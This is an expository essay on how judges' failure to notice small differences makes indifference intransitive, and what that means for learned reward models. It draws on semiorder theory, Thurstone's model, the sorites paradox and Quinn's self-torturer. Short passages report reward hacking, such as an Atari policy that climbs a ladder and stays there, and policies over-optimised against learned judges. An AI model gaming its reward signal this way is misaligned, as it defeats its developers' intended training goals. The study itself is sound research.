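# Intransitive indistinguishability and exploitability in learned reward models

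## Reward models, comparisons and undetected differences

A reward model is a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a real-valued score. Developers use these scores to train language models on qualities that no program can check, such as tone or clarity. They derive the scores from comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two responses. A neural network trained on thousands of these comparisons learns to predict the judge's picks, and its output is the score.

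Judges miss small differences between responses. Suppose a judge compares three responses to the same prompt and finds A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but prefers C to A. Even a careful judge can do this, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. If a tie means equal quality, the three verdicts do not fit on a single scale, because A and C would both be equal to B and therefore to each other.

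A training process that assigns numbers to A, B and C will therefore change something in the judge's answers. This leaves open what changes and whether the change does any harm. Philosophers and economists have long worried that intransitive preferences expose an agent to a "money pump", a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it poorer. It is not obvious that this worry applies to a reward model, since its scores cannot be intransitive.

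### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual pipeline goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A network learned a reward function from their choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The policy is the model that chooses the actions or, in the case of a language model, writes the responses. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge in full, and the learned reward function let them give feedback on less than 1% of it.

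Language-model developers run the same loop on text. In the textbook version, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model, then sample responses and optimise the policy against their scores. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, it is used largely for style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". These are also the qualities on which a judge is most likely to be unable to tell two responses apart.

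Because the optimiser works only on the score, it can raise the learned reward while lowering what the designers wanted it to measure. This is called reward hacking. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, recounts a case from the Atari experiments. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward function fitted to people's choices assigned value to climbing the ladder in itself, and the policy climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Nobody had overlooked a small difference in this case. Undetected differences are at most one of several causes of reward hacking.

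### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(C beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(C) − r(A))))

Here r(C) and r(A) are the two scores. If r(C) is 1.5 and r(A) is 0.5, the gap is 1 and C should win about 73% of the time. A gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

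Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks the response that seems to have the higher utility. The difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions an exact tie has probability zero, so the model has no outcome for "I can't tell". A score gap of zero gives a prediction of 50%, which means that annotators split evenly, but the same gap also has to represent the case where every annotator reports that the responses look the same.

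The data are also much sparser than the formula suggests. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models. The site collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in just one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 verdicts. All three comparisons among A, B and C will therefore seldom appear in the training data. The network is trained on scattered pairs and predicts the other comparisons from features of the text, so a judge's intransitivity can go undetected in the data.

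### What one number per response rules out

A judge strictly prefers C to A when it reports that C is better, and is indifferent when it reports neither as better. Two options are indistinguishable for a judge if it reports no difference when comparing them directly. A judge can be indifferent because it has concluded that two responses are equally good or because it has failed to notice that one is better, and the label is the same in both cases. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. A cycle is a set of strict preferences that loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

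Any ranking of responses by a single real-valued score has transitive strict preference and transitive indifference, whatever the judge was like, because "greater than" and "equal to" are both transitive for real numbers. Cycles are impossible because, as *REBEL* (2024) points out, the score of each option in a loop of three would have to exceed itself. A single score also cannot represent the preferences of the judge from the opening. If A and B have equal scores, and B and C have equal scores, then A and C must have equal scores too, which contradicts C's win over A.

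The fitted scores will usually be something like 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.5 for C. They preserve the judge's ranking of C above A but also rank B above A and C above B, which the judge never did. Whether those extra rankings are errors depends on why the judge was intransitive.

### Undetected differences, cycles and noise

One possible reason is a detection threshold. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) restates a rule that Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. Under this rule, a judge prefers C to A only if u(C) > u(A) + δ, where u is the value of each option to the judge and δ is the largest difference that the judge fails to detect. The resulting pattern is called a semiorder, in which strict preference is transitive but indifference is not. The extra rankings in the fitted score are then correct. Since C beats A, u(C) exceeds u(A) by more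 than δ. Since B ties with C, u(B) is at most δ below u(C), and therefore above u(A). The same reasoning puts C above B. The judge's answers all depend on a single hidden scale, so the comparison of C with A provides evidence of differences that the judge did not detect in the other two comparisons.

Cycles of strict preference don't come from such a scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces them to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. For example, accuracy might decide between A and B, warmth between B and C, and length between C and A. Pooling several people's preferences can also produce a cycle, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score fitted to these majorities must get at least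 one of them wrong. Some researchers have therefore turned to pairwise preference models, which take two responses and predict which is better without giving each its own score.

Judges can also be inconsistent, answering the same question differently on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Such noise can look like a cyclic preference. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks at random in each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time even though the judge has no cyclic preference.

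Repeating a comparison helps distinguish random error from a fixed threshold. Random errors average out over many trials, but a judge with a fixed threshold calls the same pair a tie every time, and only a comparison with a third response will reveal the difference. Averaging can require many judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that it takes about 731 decisive judgments to establish that a model with a true win rate of 56% is better than its rival. A smaller sample that finds no difference is therefore very weak evidence that the two are equal. Inconsistency can also accompany a systematic bias, which averaging does not remove. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

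Some simulations already model undetected differences separately from wrong labels. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes one artificial judge that reports a tie whenever two returns differ by less than 0.5% of the recent average, and another that detects differences normally but mislabels 10% of queries.

### Where indistinguishability enters

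In a real pipeline, indistinguishability can come from the judge's labels, from a tolerance applied to the scores, or from a judge that compares pairs without scoring them.

Undetected differences appear most obviously in preference labels. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite a request for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. Across ten reward models, the average score gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, yet the dataset marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Such pairs are not rare. *TODO* (2024) counts identical quality scores in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, and ties in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

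Developers differ in how they handle pairs with no clear preference. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, trained on a label split evenly between them, and left out pairs that people could not compare. Many later datasets force a choice. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, early preference data for Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues offered annotators three strengths of preference in each direction and no tie. Some pairs still averaged and rounded to zero because annotators had leaned in opposite directions, and the team excluded those pairs from reward-model training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the Llama 3 reward model.

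Dropping a tie from the training data removes one source of pressure to keep the two responses' scores close. The network still scores both responses, so their scores may be far apart.

A tolerance is applied after the scores have been fitted, when a designer decides that gaps up to some size ε will count as ties. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) uses several reward functions in order of priority, each with its own ε, so that a negligible difference on one leaves the decision to the next. If A, B and C score 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, as before, and ε is 0.6, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. This is the same pattern as in the opening example, even though the underlying scores are transitive. Anyone who doubts one of these ties can look up the scores, which isn't possible when the tie comes from a judge failing to see a difference.

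The remaining approach is to use a judge that only compares responses. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's developers used such a judge to rate 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so they arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours. Two visibly different responses may therefore never be compared with each other. In each comparison, the judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, plus a ranking from 1 to 6 that indicates which is better. If the helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. Because its midpoint is 3.5, any whole-number ranking separates the two scores by at least one point. The developers then average each response's scores from its two comparisons into a single numerical reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the pairwise judge but compares every pair.

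Other developers train without numerical scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies directly on verdicts of "A" or "B", using a method that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded it if the verdicts cancelled out, which is another way of dropping ties. The policies were still over-optimised. With one judge, the policy's Elo rating under a separate reference model peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The reference model was itself a learned judge, which agreed with human readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, so the measured size of the fall depends on that model's accuracy.

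## How a discrimination threshold makes indifference intransitive

In the nineteenth century, psychologists began measuring the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect, which they called the just noticeable difference. Under Weber's law, which *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* dates to 1834, this difference is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Someone who needs an extra 15 grams to feel that a 100-gram weight has become heavier would need an extra 150 grams for a one-kilogram weight. Gustav Fechner later proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

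The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, saw a logical problem in experiments where people compared weights. They could not tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, but they readily told 10 from 12. Poincaré summed this up as A = B, B = C, A < C, which is a contradiction if read literally. He thought that people escape it by supposing that A does differ from B, and B from C, but that their senses miss the differences. The problem recurs with better instruments, because even if a microscope separates A from B, there will be some D between them that nobody can distinguish from either.

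Economists found the same pattern in preferences. Their standard theory assumes that indifference is transitive, which lets them group equally good options and draw each group as an indifference curve. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory without that assumption because people do not discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. His best-known example, quoted in Suzuki's (2010) *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagined 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he is indifferent between each pair of neighbours. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent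 between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

### One scale and one threshold

With x ≻ y standing for "x beats y", the simplest form of Luce's threshold rule is:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

The judge reports a tie, written x ~ y, whenever the two values differ by δ or less.

Suppose u(A) = 0, u(B) = 0.6, u(C) = 1.2 and δ = 1. B is better than A by 0.6, which is too little to notice, so A ~ B. C is better than B by another 0.6, so B ~ C. But C is better than A by 1.2, so C ≻ A.

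A threshold makes indifference intransitive only if some option's value lies between those of two distinguishable options. If B's value were 0 instead of 0.6, B would tie with A and lose to C, and the three verdicts would fit an ordinary ranking. If δ were zero, only options of equal value would tie, so indifference would always be transitive.

Under Weber's law, the just noticeable difference grows with the stimulus, but a constant δ still works if the stimulus is measured on a logarithmic scale. If a person notices that x is heavier than y only when x > 1.15y, then the condition is log x > log y + log 1.15, and the threshold is the constant log 1.15. Luce allowed the threshold to vary by using a function that gives the just noticeable difference at each level of utility.

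### What the axioms rule out

Nobody observes u directly. An experimenter has only the verdicts, and needs some way to tell whether a single scale with a constant threshold could have produced them. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's axioms to three conditions, which have to hold for all options w, x, y and z. Suzuki gives them these names:

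- Irreflexivity: x ≻ x is never true.
- Intervality: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- Semitransitivity: if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Irreflexivity means that no option beats itself. This holds under the threshold rule because u(x) cannot exceed itself by more than δ.

Intervality requires that if w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x. To see why this holds, suppose that w is at least as good as y. Since y is more than δ above z, w is too, so w beats z. If y is better than w, the same reasoning shows that y beats x. The axiom therefore rules out the case where w beats x and y beats z, but w and x each tie with both y and z.

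Semitransitivity rules out an option that ties with everything in a chain of wins. If w beats x and x beats y, then w is more than 2δ above y. An option z can't tie with both w and y, because it would have to lie within δ of each, so either w beats z or z beats y.

The verdicts on A, B and C satisfy all three axioms, which is easy to check because C ≻ A is the only win among them. Scott and Suppes point out that the check generally requires comparing options four at a time, whereas groups of three are enough for an ordinary ranking. Most preference datasets are too sparse for either check.

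### From the verdicts back to a scale

Scott and Suppes also proved that the axioms are sufficient when the set of options is finite. For any positive δ, a pattern of verdicts on a finite set satisfies the three axioms if and only if there is a function u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. The choice of δ does not matter, because multiplying u and δ by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged. Mathematicians usually define a semiorder by the axioms, and on a finite set this definition is equivalent to the threshold rule.

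The proof constructs the numbers by first putting the options in order. If two options tie with each other but fare differently against a third, the one that fares better ranks higher. Options that fare the same against every other option get the same number.

Scott and Suppes then assign values from the bottom up, using a threshold of 1. The lowest option gets 0, and those that tie with it get fractions below 1. Each further option must be more than 1 above the highest option it beats and at most 1 above the lowest option it ties with. They place it 1 above a weighted average of those two options' values, with weights that also keep it above every option already placed. Applied to A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A, this gives 0 to A, 1/2 to B and 4/3 to C.

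Those values produce the same verdicts as the 0, 0.6 and 1.2 from the worked case. So although the theorem guarantees that a suitable scale exists, the verdicts don't determine how far apart the options are on it. The scale u also doesn't have to measure quality. If a judge prefers the longer response whenever the difference in length is noticeable, the verdicts form a semiorder in which u is length.

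The theorem can fail for infinite sets. One counterexample is an endless series of options, each of which beats all the earlier ones, plus one more option that beats the entire series. These verdicts satisfy the axioms, but each option in the series must score more than δ above the one before, so the scores grow without limit and no real number is high enough for the top option. Without a threshold, an ordinary score would work, with 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on for the series and 1 for the top option.

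The series violates a condition called regularity, which is necessary for a representation with a constant threshold, as *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes. *Debreu's open gap lemma for semiorders* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of semiorders, regularity and a separability condition are together sufficient. This problem does not arise in practice for language models, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can write only finitely many responses.

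### Why a semiorder has no strict cycles

Strict preference in a semiorder is always transitive, even though indifference may not be. Suppose that w ≻ x and x ≻ y. Intervality applies even when two strict preferences share an option, so it gives w ≻ y or x ≻ x. Irreflexivity rules out x ≻ x, so w ≻ y.

A semiorder contains no strict cycle of any length. If there were a cycle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁, transitivity would give x₁ ≻ x₁, which irreflexivity excludes. On the scale, each step in the chain lowers the value by more than δ, so the chain cannot return to the value where it started.

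Loops that include ties are possible, as C ≻ A, A ~ B and B ~ C show, but the threshold restricts these as well. If a loop has k wins, all in the same direction, and m ties, then following it from loser to winner raises the value by more than kδ across the wins. The ties must cancel this rise, and each can lower the value by at most δ, so the loop must have more ties than wins (m > k). The smallest such loop has one win and two ties, like the one through A, B and C.

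This count also explains the axioms. A loop of two wins and two ties would have too few ties. Intervality excludes the loop in which wins and ties alternate, and semitransitivity excludes the one in which the two wins are consecutive.

A constant threshold on a single scale cannot fully explain a strict cycle in a judge's verdicts. Such a cycle can arise, for instance, when the judge compares accuracy first and considers warmth only if the responses are too close in accuracy to tell apart, a pattern known as a lexicographic semiorder.

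### How many steps it takes

Consider a chain in which each option is better than the one before by the same amount s, where s is no larger than δ. The judge reports a tie at every step. After n steps the last option is better than the first by ns, assuming that the small differences do add up along one scale, which some philosophers dispute. The judge can tell the two ends apart once ns > δ, and the smallest whole number for which this holds is:

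n = ⌊δ/s⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down". In the worked case, δ/s is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, which rounds down to 1, so n = 2. If the steps were exactly 0.5, two of them would add up to 1, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the judge would need a third step.

The formula can also be used to infer the threshold from the number of steps. In the experiment Poincaré described, the steps were 1 gram and people noticed the change after two of them, so their threshold must have been at least 1 gram and less than 2. Luce did not specify a threshold for his coffee drinker. If it were half a cube, the drinker would first taste a difference from the original cup at the fifty-first step. If he compared only neighbouring cups, he would reach five cubes without reporting any difference.

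Luce's steps are much smaller than they need to be. A step can be as large as δ and still go unnoticed, so covering a total difference of D takes only D/δ steps, rounded up. The same drinker could go from one cube to five in eight undetected steps of half a cube.

A more discerning judge makes the chain longer but does not eliminate it. Halving δ roughly doubles the number of undetected steps needed to cover a given distance. As long as δ is above zero and the options are spaced closely enough, some chain of ties will connect two options that the judge can tell apart. Whether the options are spaced that closely is an empirical question. Amounts of sugar vary almost continuously, but two answers to an arithmetic question may have nothing of intermediate quality between them.

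### When the threshold varies by option

Some options are harder to judge than others. A reader might judge the quality of a short answer precisely but have only a rough idea of how good a long technical one is. Neither a single δ nor a change of scale can describe this difference, because the two answers may be equally good.

Interval orders allow the threshold to differ between options. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) describes each option i as having a range of values from a lower limit ℓ(i) to an upper limit h(i). Option j beats i exactly when h(i) < ℓ(j), meaning that j's range lies entirely above i's. The width of an option's range acts as its threshold. If all the ranges have the same width, the result is a semiorder. Peter Fishburn in 1970 and Boris Mirkin in 1972 independently worked out which patterns of verdicts form interval orders.

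Suppose a reader rates three short answers at 1 to 2, 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, and a long one at 1.5 to 7.5. The third short answer beats the second, and the second beats the first. The long answer's range overlaps with all three of theirs, so it ties with each of them, which violates semitransitivity.

Interval orders still satisfy irreflexivity and intervality, the only two axioms used to prove that strict preference is transitive, so they have no strict cycles either. But the limit on loops with ties no longer holds. The long answer completes a loop of two wins and two ties, and with more short answers spaced out between the first and the third, the loop could have any number of wins and still only two ties. The reader could exchange the best short answer for the long one, and then the long one for the worst short answer, without noticing a loss at either step. The unnoticed loss from two such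 exchanges could never exceed 2δ with a constant threshold, but it can be any size if the range is wide enough.

### When detection is gradual

Real judges are less consistent than a sharp threshold implies. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone traced the just noticeable difference to this inconsistency. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression each sample makes fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever seems better at the time.

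He defined the scale so that the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution, and took the most common impression as the sample's value, S. Let x₁₂ be the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to sample 1's share of wins over sample 2. Then:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two samples' impressions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. An ambiguous sample has a large σ, much as an option that is hard to judge has a wide range in an interval order. In Thurstone's simplest case, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is zero, so the gap is 1.414 times x₁₂ in units of the common standard deviation.

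This version is close to the Bradley–Terry model, which has a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Applied to the values 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the three accounts give:

| Comparison | Gap | Sharp threshold, δ = 1 | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with A | 0.6 | tie | B wins 66% | B wins 65% |
| C with B | 0.6 | tie | C wins 66% | C wins 65% |
| C with A | 1.2 | C wins | C wins 80% | C wins 77% |

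In Thurstone's model, even a tiny difference between two options shifts the odds of which one wins, so the just noticeable difference has to be set by convention. One convention is the gap at which the better option wins 75% of the time, which is about 0.95 in the table's units. If a researcher counts any majority below 75% as a tie, A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A, just as under a sharp threshold.

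A gap can also be too small for a realistic experiment to detect. A gap of 0.01 gives the better option 50.3% of the wins, and its lead over 50% would reach two standard errors only after about 125,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the smallest gap that a researcher can establish in this way. A limited number of comparisons therefore works much like a threshold, even if the judge has none.

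Thurstone started from repeated judgments by one person, then extended the method to groups in which each person judges each pair once, which is closer to how developers collect preference data. He thought the extension was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features divided the group.

Thurstone's method does not allow a verdict of "equal". It assumes that the judge acts on any momentary difference, which he conceded was probably not quite right for very small ones. A judge can have both fluctuating impressions and a threshold. Suppose that the values are as in the table, and that the judge reports a tie whenever the two impressions are within 1 of each other. Over repeated comparisons, B will beat A 39% of the time, A will beat B 13% of the time, and the remaining 48% will be ties. B therefore wins three quarters of the comparisons that are not ties, although the gap of 0.6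 is below the threshold. Repetition reveals the difference because the judge's impressions fluctuate. A language model that judges without random sampling returns nearly the same verdict each time, so repeating a comparison that ended in a tie reveals little more.

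## Whether a series of undetectable steps can add up to a large difference

Luce's coffee drinker can go from one cube of sugar to five in steps too small for him to taste. The threshold model explains this by assuming that every extra hundredth of a cube makes the coffee slightly worse for him, even though he can't taste the difference. Some philosophers doubt that assumption, particularly for experiences such as pain. If two settings of an electric current feel the same, it is hard to see how one can hurt more than the other. But then it is also hard to explain how a thousand small increases in the current can make the pain worse when no single increase does.

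### The sorites paradox

This puzzle is a relative of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. For any number n, if n grains do not make a heap, then n + 1 grains do not make a heap.
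3. Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

Both premises look true and the logic looks sound, but the conclusion is false. Philosophers call premise 2 a tolerance principle, because a change of one grain does not seem to affect whether the word "heap" applies.

Most proposed solutions reject premise 2. On the epistemic view, some exact number of grains is enough for a heap, but nobody can find out what it is. Supervaluationists think that ordinary usage leaves the boundary undecided, but that one grain would make the difference wherever people drew it. On their view, premise 2 is therefore false even though no particular grain is decisive. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, and that "this is a heap" becomes slightly truer with each added grain.

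In this version, the facts about the pile are all in plain view. A person can count every grain and still not know where heaps begin. The version for perception depends instead on what someone can feel:

1. With the current off, a person feels no pain.
2. Each setting of the dial feels the same as the next.
3. If two settings feel the same and one is painless, so is the other.
4. Therefore, the highest setting is painless.

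The same argument can be made about value. If each cup of coffee is exactly as good as the next because the two taste the same, then the first cup is exactly as good as the last, since "exactly as good as" is transitive. The first step fails in Luce's model, because two cups that the drinker can't tell apart may still differ in value by up to δ. This reply is harder to accept for pain, because it would mean that one setting can hurt more than another without feeling any worse, which sounds like a contradiction.

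### Quinn's self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out and compare as many settings as he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up one notch for $10,000. He can never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but settings far enough apart feel different, and the highest ones are agonising.

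Every week he has the same reason to advance, because he gets another $10,000 for no extra pain that he can feel. If he always advances, he ends up with $10 million and a life of agony, and he would gladly return the money to get back to 0. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up the dial, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Without the money he would be indifferent between neighbouring settings, like the coffee drinker. The payments break each tie in favour of the higher setting, which turns the chain of ties into a strict cycle.

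Quinn thought that such preferences were perfectly natural. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he compares the man to someone who likes food but cares about his looks. One more bite gives him pleasure without visibly changing his looks, but very many bites do change them. Quinn suggests that smoking and idleness may work the same way. Portmore adds in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that Quinn saw no use in telling the man to get more rational preferences, because the question is how he should act on the ones he has. Quinn's answer was that the man should pick a reasonable stopping point and keep to it, even though he will then prefer to go one notch further. Standard theories of rational choice don't allow him to stop there, because they require an agent to take whichever available option he prefers.

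### Whether the preferences are a mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, also defend the man's preferences, but they don't think he needs a plan. They compare avoiding pain to writing a book. No single hour of work determines whether the book gets finished, yet an author who always found something better to do would never finish it. The project requires enough work overall. It also permits the author to write on a given afternoon, even if reading another newspaper article instead would do the book no harm. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, and he may stop at any of a range of settings. If he goes too far, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single turn of the dial was.

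Tenenbaum and Raffman rely mainly on what people would say about a single offer. Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. But if the self-torturer should refuse the next notch because the extra pain outweighs the money, it seems Barry should refuse the injection too. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the right choice depends on whether the offer is part of a series, which standard theories cannot accommodate if the pain and the money are the same either way.

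*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that either project is vague. The interest in avoiding pain is merely graded, because less pain is always better and there is no blurred level at which a person has succeeded in avoiding it. Writing a book is similar, since it would be strange for an author to aim only at some vague level of sufficiency. If this is right about pain, then a man who would return all $10 million to escape the pain values his relief at $10 million or more, which averages at least $10,000 per notch. Avoiding the pain added by the first few notches is worth almost nothing to him, so avoiding the pain added by some later ones must be worth more than he is paid for them. This calculation assumes that every setting has an overall value in which pain and money can offset each other. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that people can always weigh vague projects in this way.

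Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the puzzle is a sorites paradox about when to stop. He starts with a man whose values are precise. Each notch brings the man money worth 5 units, but also increases the total harm from the pain by about a third. His net gain peaks at about 32 units at setting 10, and from setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. The first harmful turn, from 10 to 11, lowers his net gain by less than one unit. A real person's values are vague, so the peak becomes a zone of settings, none of which is clearly the best. "One more turn is always worth it" is then a tolerance principle like premise 2, and false for the same reason. The man should stop somewhere in the zone.

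Tenenbaum and Raffman had considered and rejected this diagnosis. In their view, the self-torturer is deciding each week whether a small increase in pain is worth the money, rather than looking for the point where bearable pain becomes unbearable. Elson replies that these decisions form a sorites series of their own, running from turns clearly worth taking to turns that clearly are not.

Elson's reply works best if each notch is slightly but noticeably more painful than the last. He admits that imperceptible increases are a problem for every view, since pain is bad only because it feels bad.

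### Why some neighbouring settings must differ

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, deny that every setting can feel the same as the next. As Tenenbaum and Raffman present the argument, the self-torturer spends a trial period trying the settings in different orders, each time describing what she feels as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on. Afterwards she receives a record of how often she used each description at each setting. Since the records for the first and last settings differ, the records for at least two neighbouring settings must differ too.

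Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, develop the argument with a self-torturer called Alice. They represent each notch by a probability distribution over levels of discomfort, because random processes in her nervous system may make the same notch feel different on different occasions. They count two notches as feeling the same only if their distributions are identical. If every notch felt the same as the one before, notch 1,000 would have the same distribution as notch 0. But Alice feels no discomfort at notch 0 and excruciating pain at notch 1,000, so at least one notch must have a different distribution from its neighbour, however small the steps are.

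They illustrate the difference with two notches near the bottom of the dial:

| | Notch 10 | Notch 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money received so far | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Probability of no discomfort | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Probability of slight discomfort | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Alice now has to decide whether $10,000 is worth an extra percentage point of slight discomfort at any given time. She may well think it is, but she can no longer argue that every turn of the dial brings her money with no downside. Voorhoeve and Binmore also discuss a version of the puzzle in which she knows about the downsides but ignores them because they are small.

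They conclude that Alice will detect a change in the current in at least some cases, however small the change is. This holds even if her senses are imperfect. They give the example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the reading stays at 0 for a long time and then jumps to 1 at one of those steps.

This seems to contradict Luce, partly because the two accounts define "the same" differently. For Voorhoeve and Binmore, two notches feel the same if they have identical distributions, a relation that is always transitive. Luce's model describes ties in direct comparisons, which need not be transitive.

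Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that comparing two notches directly can miss a difference between them, and call such notches indistinguishable "in isolation". Suppose that when Alice goes straight from notch 0 to notch 750, she reports "great pain" 51% of the time and "very great pain" 49% of the time, and that these percentages are reversed when she goes straight from 0 to 751. But when she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, she gives each description exactly half the time at both notches, because what she feels depends partly on the current she has just experienced. She could alternate between them for years without finding the difference. She might also miss it if she always remembers the previous notch as feeling like the present one.

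Two settings that feel the same when compared directly can sometimes be told apart by comparing each with a third. Quinn had hoped for a case with steps too small to detect even this way, but Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that such a case is impossible. A short version of the proof starts from the lowest setting that the self-torturer can tell apart from 0. She can't tell the setting just below it from 0, so comparing each of the two with 0 reveals a difference between them. Suppose she notices a difference of 20 notches but not of 19. Settings 30 and 31 feel the same when she compares them directly, but she can tell them apart by comparing each with 11, because only 31 is far enough from 11 to feel different.

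Tenenbaum and Raffman still doubt that these hidden differences matter to her. She might care only about how she feels at the moment, and the descriptions she would give at other times don't show that she feels a difference now. This is a fair objection to the claim that a particular turn of the dial hurts her, but it doesn't explain how a long series of turns takes her from comfort to agony if none of them changes how she is likely to feel.

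### Halpern's model of perceptions and reports

The kilovolt meter doesn't quite fit Quinn's description. If Alice's senses worked like the meter, she could feel the difference between the two notches on either side of a jump. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, shows what else a model needs so that no neighbouring pair seems different. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor sensitive only to tens of grains of sugar. The sensor reads 0 for a cup with 0 to 9 grains, 1 for a cup with 10 to 19 grains, and so on. If the sensor were perfectly reliable, indistinguishability would be transitive, because all the cups with the same reading would form a group. But the robot could then tell 9 grains from 10.

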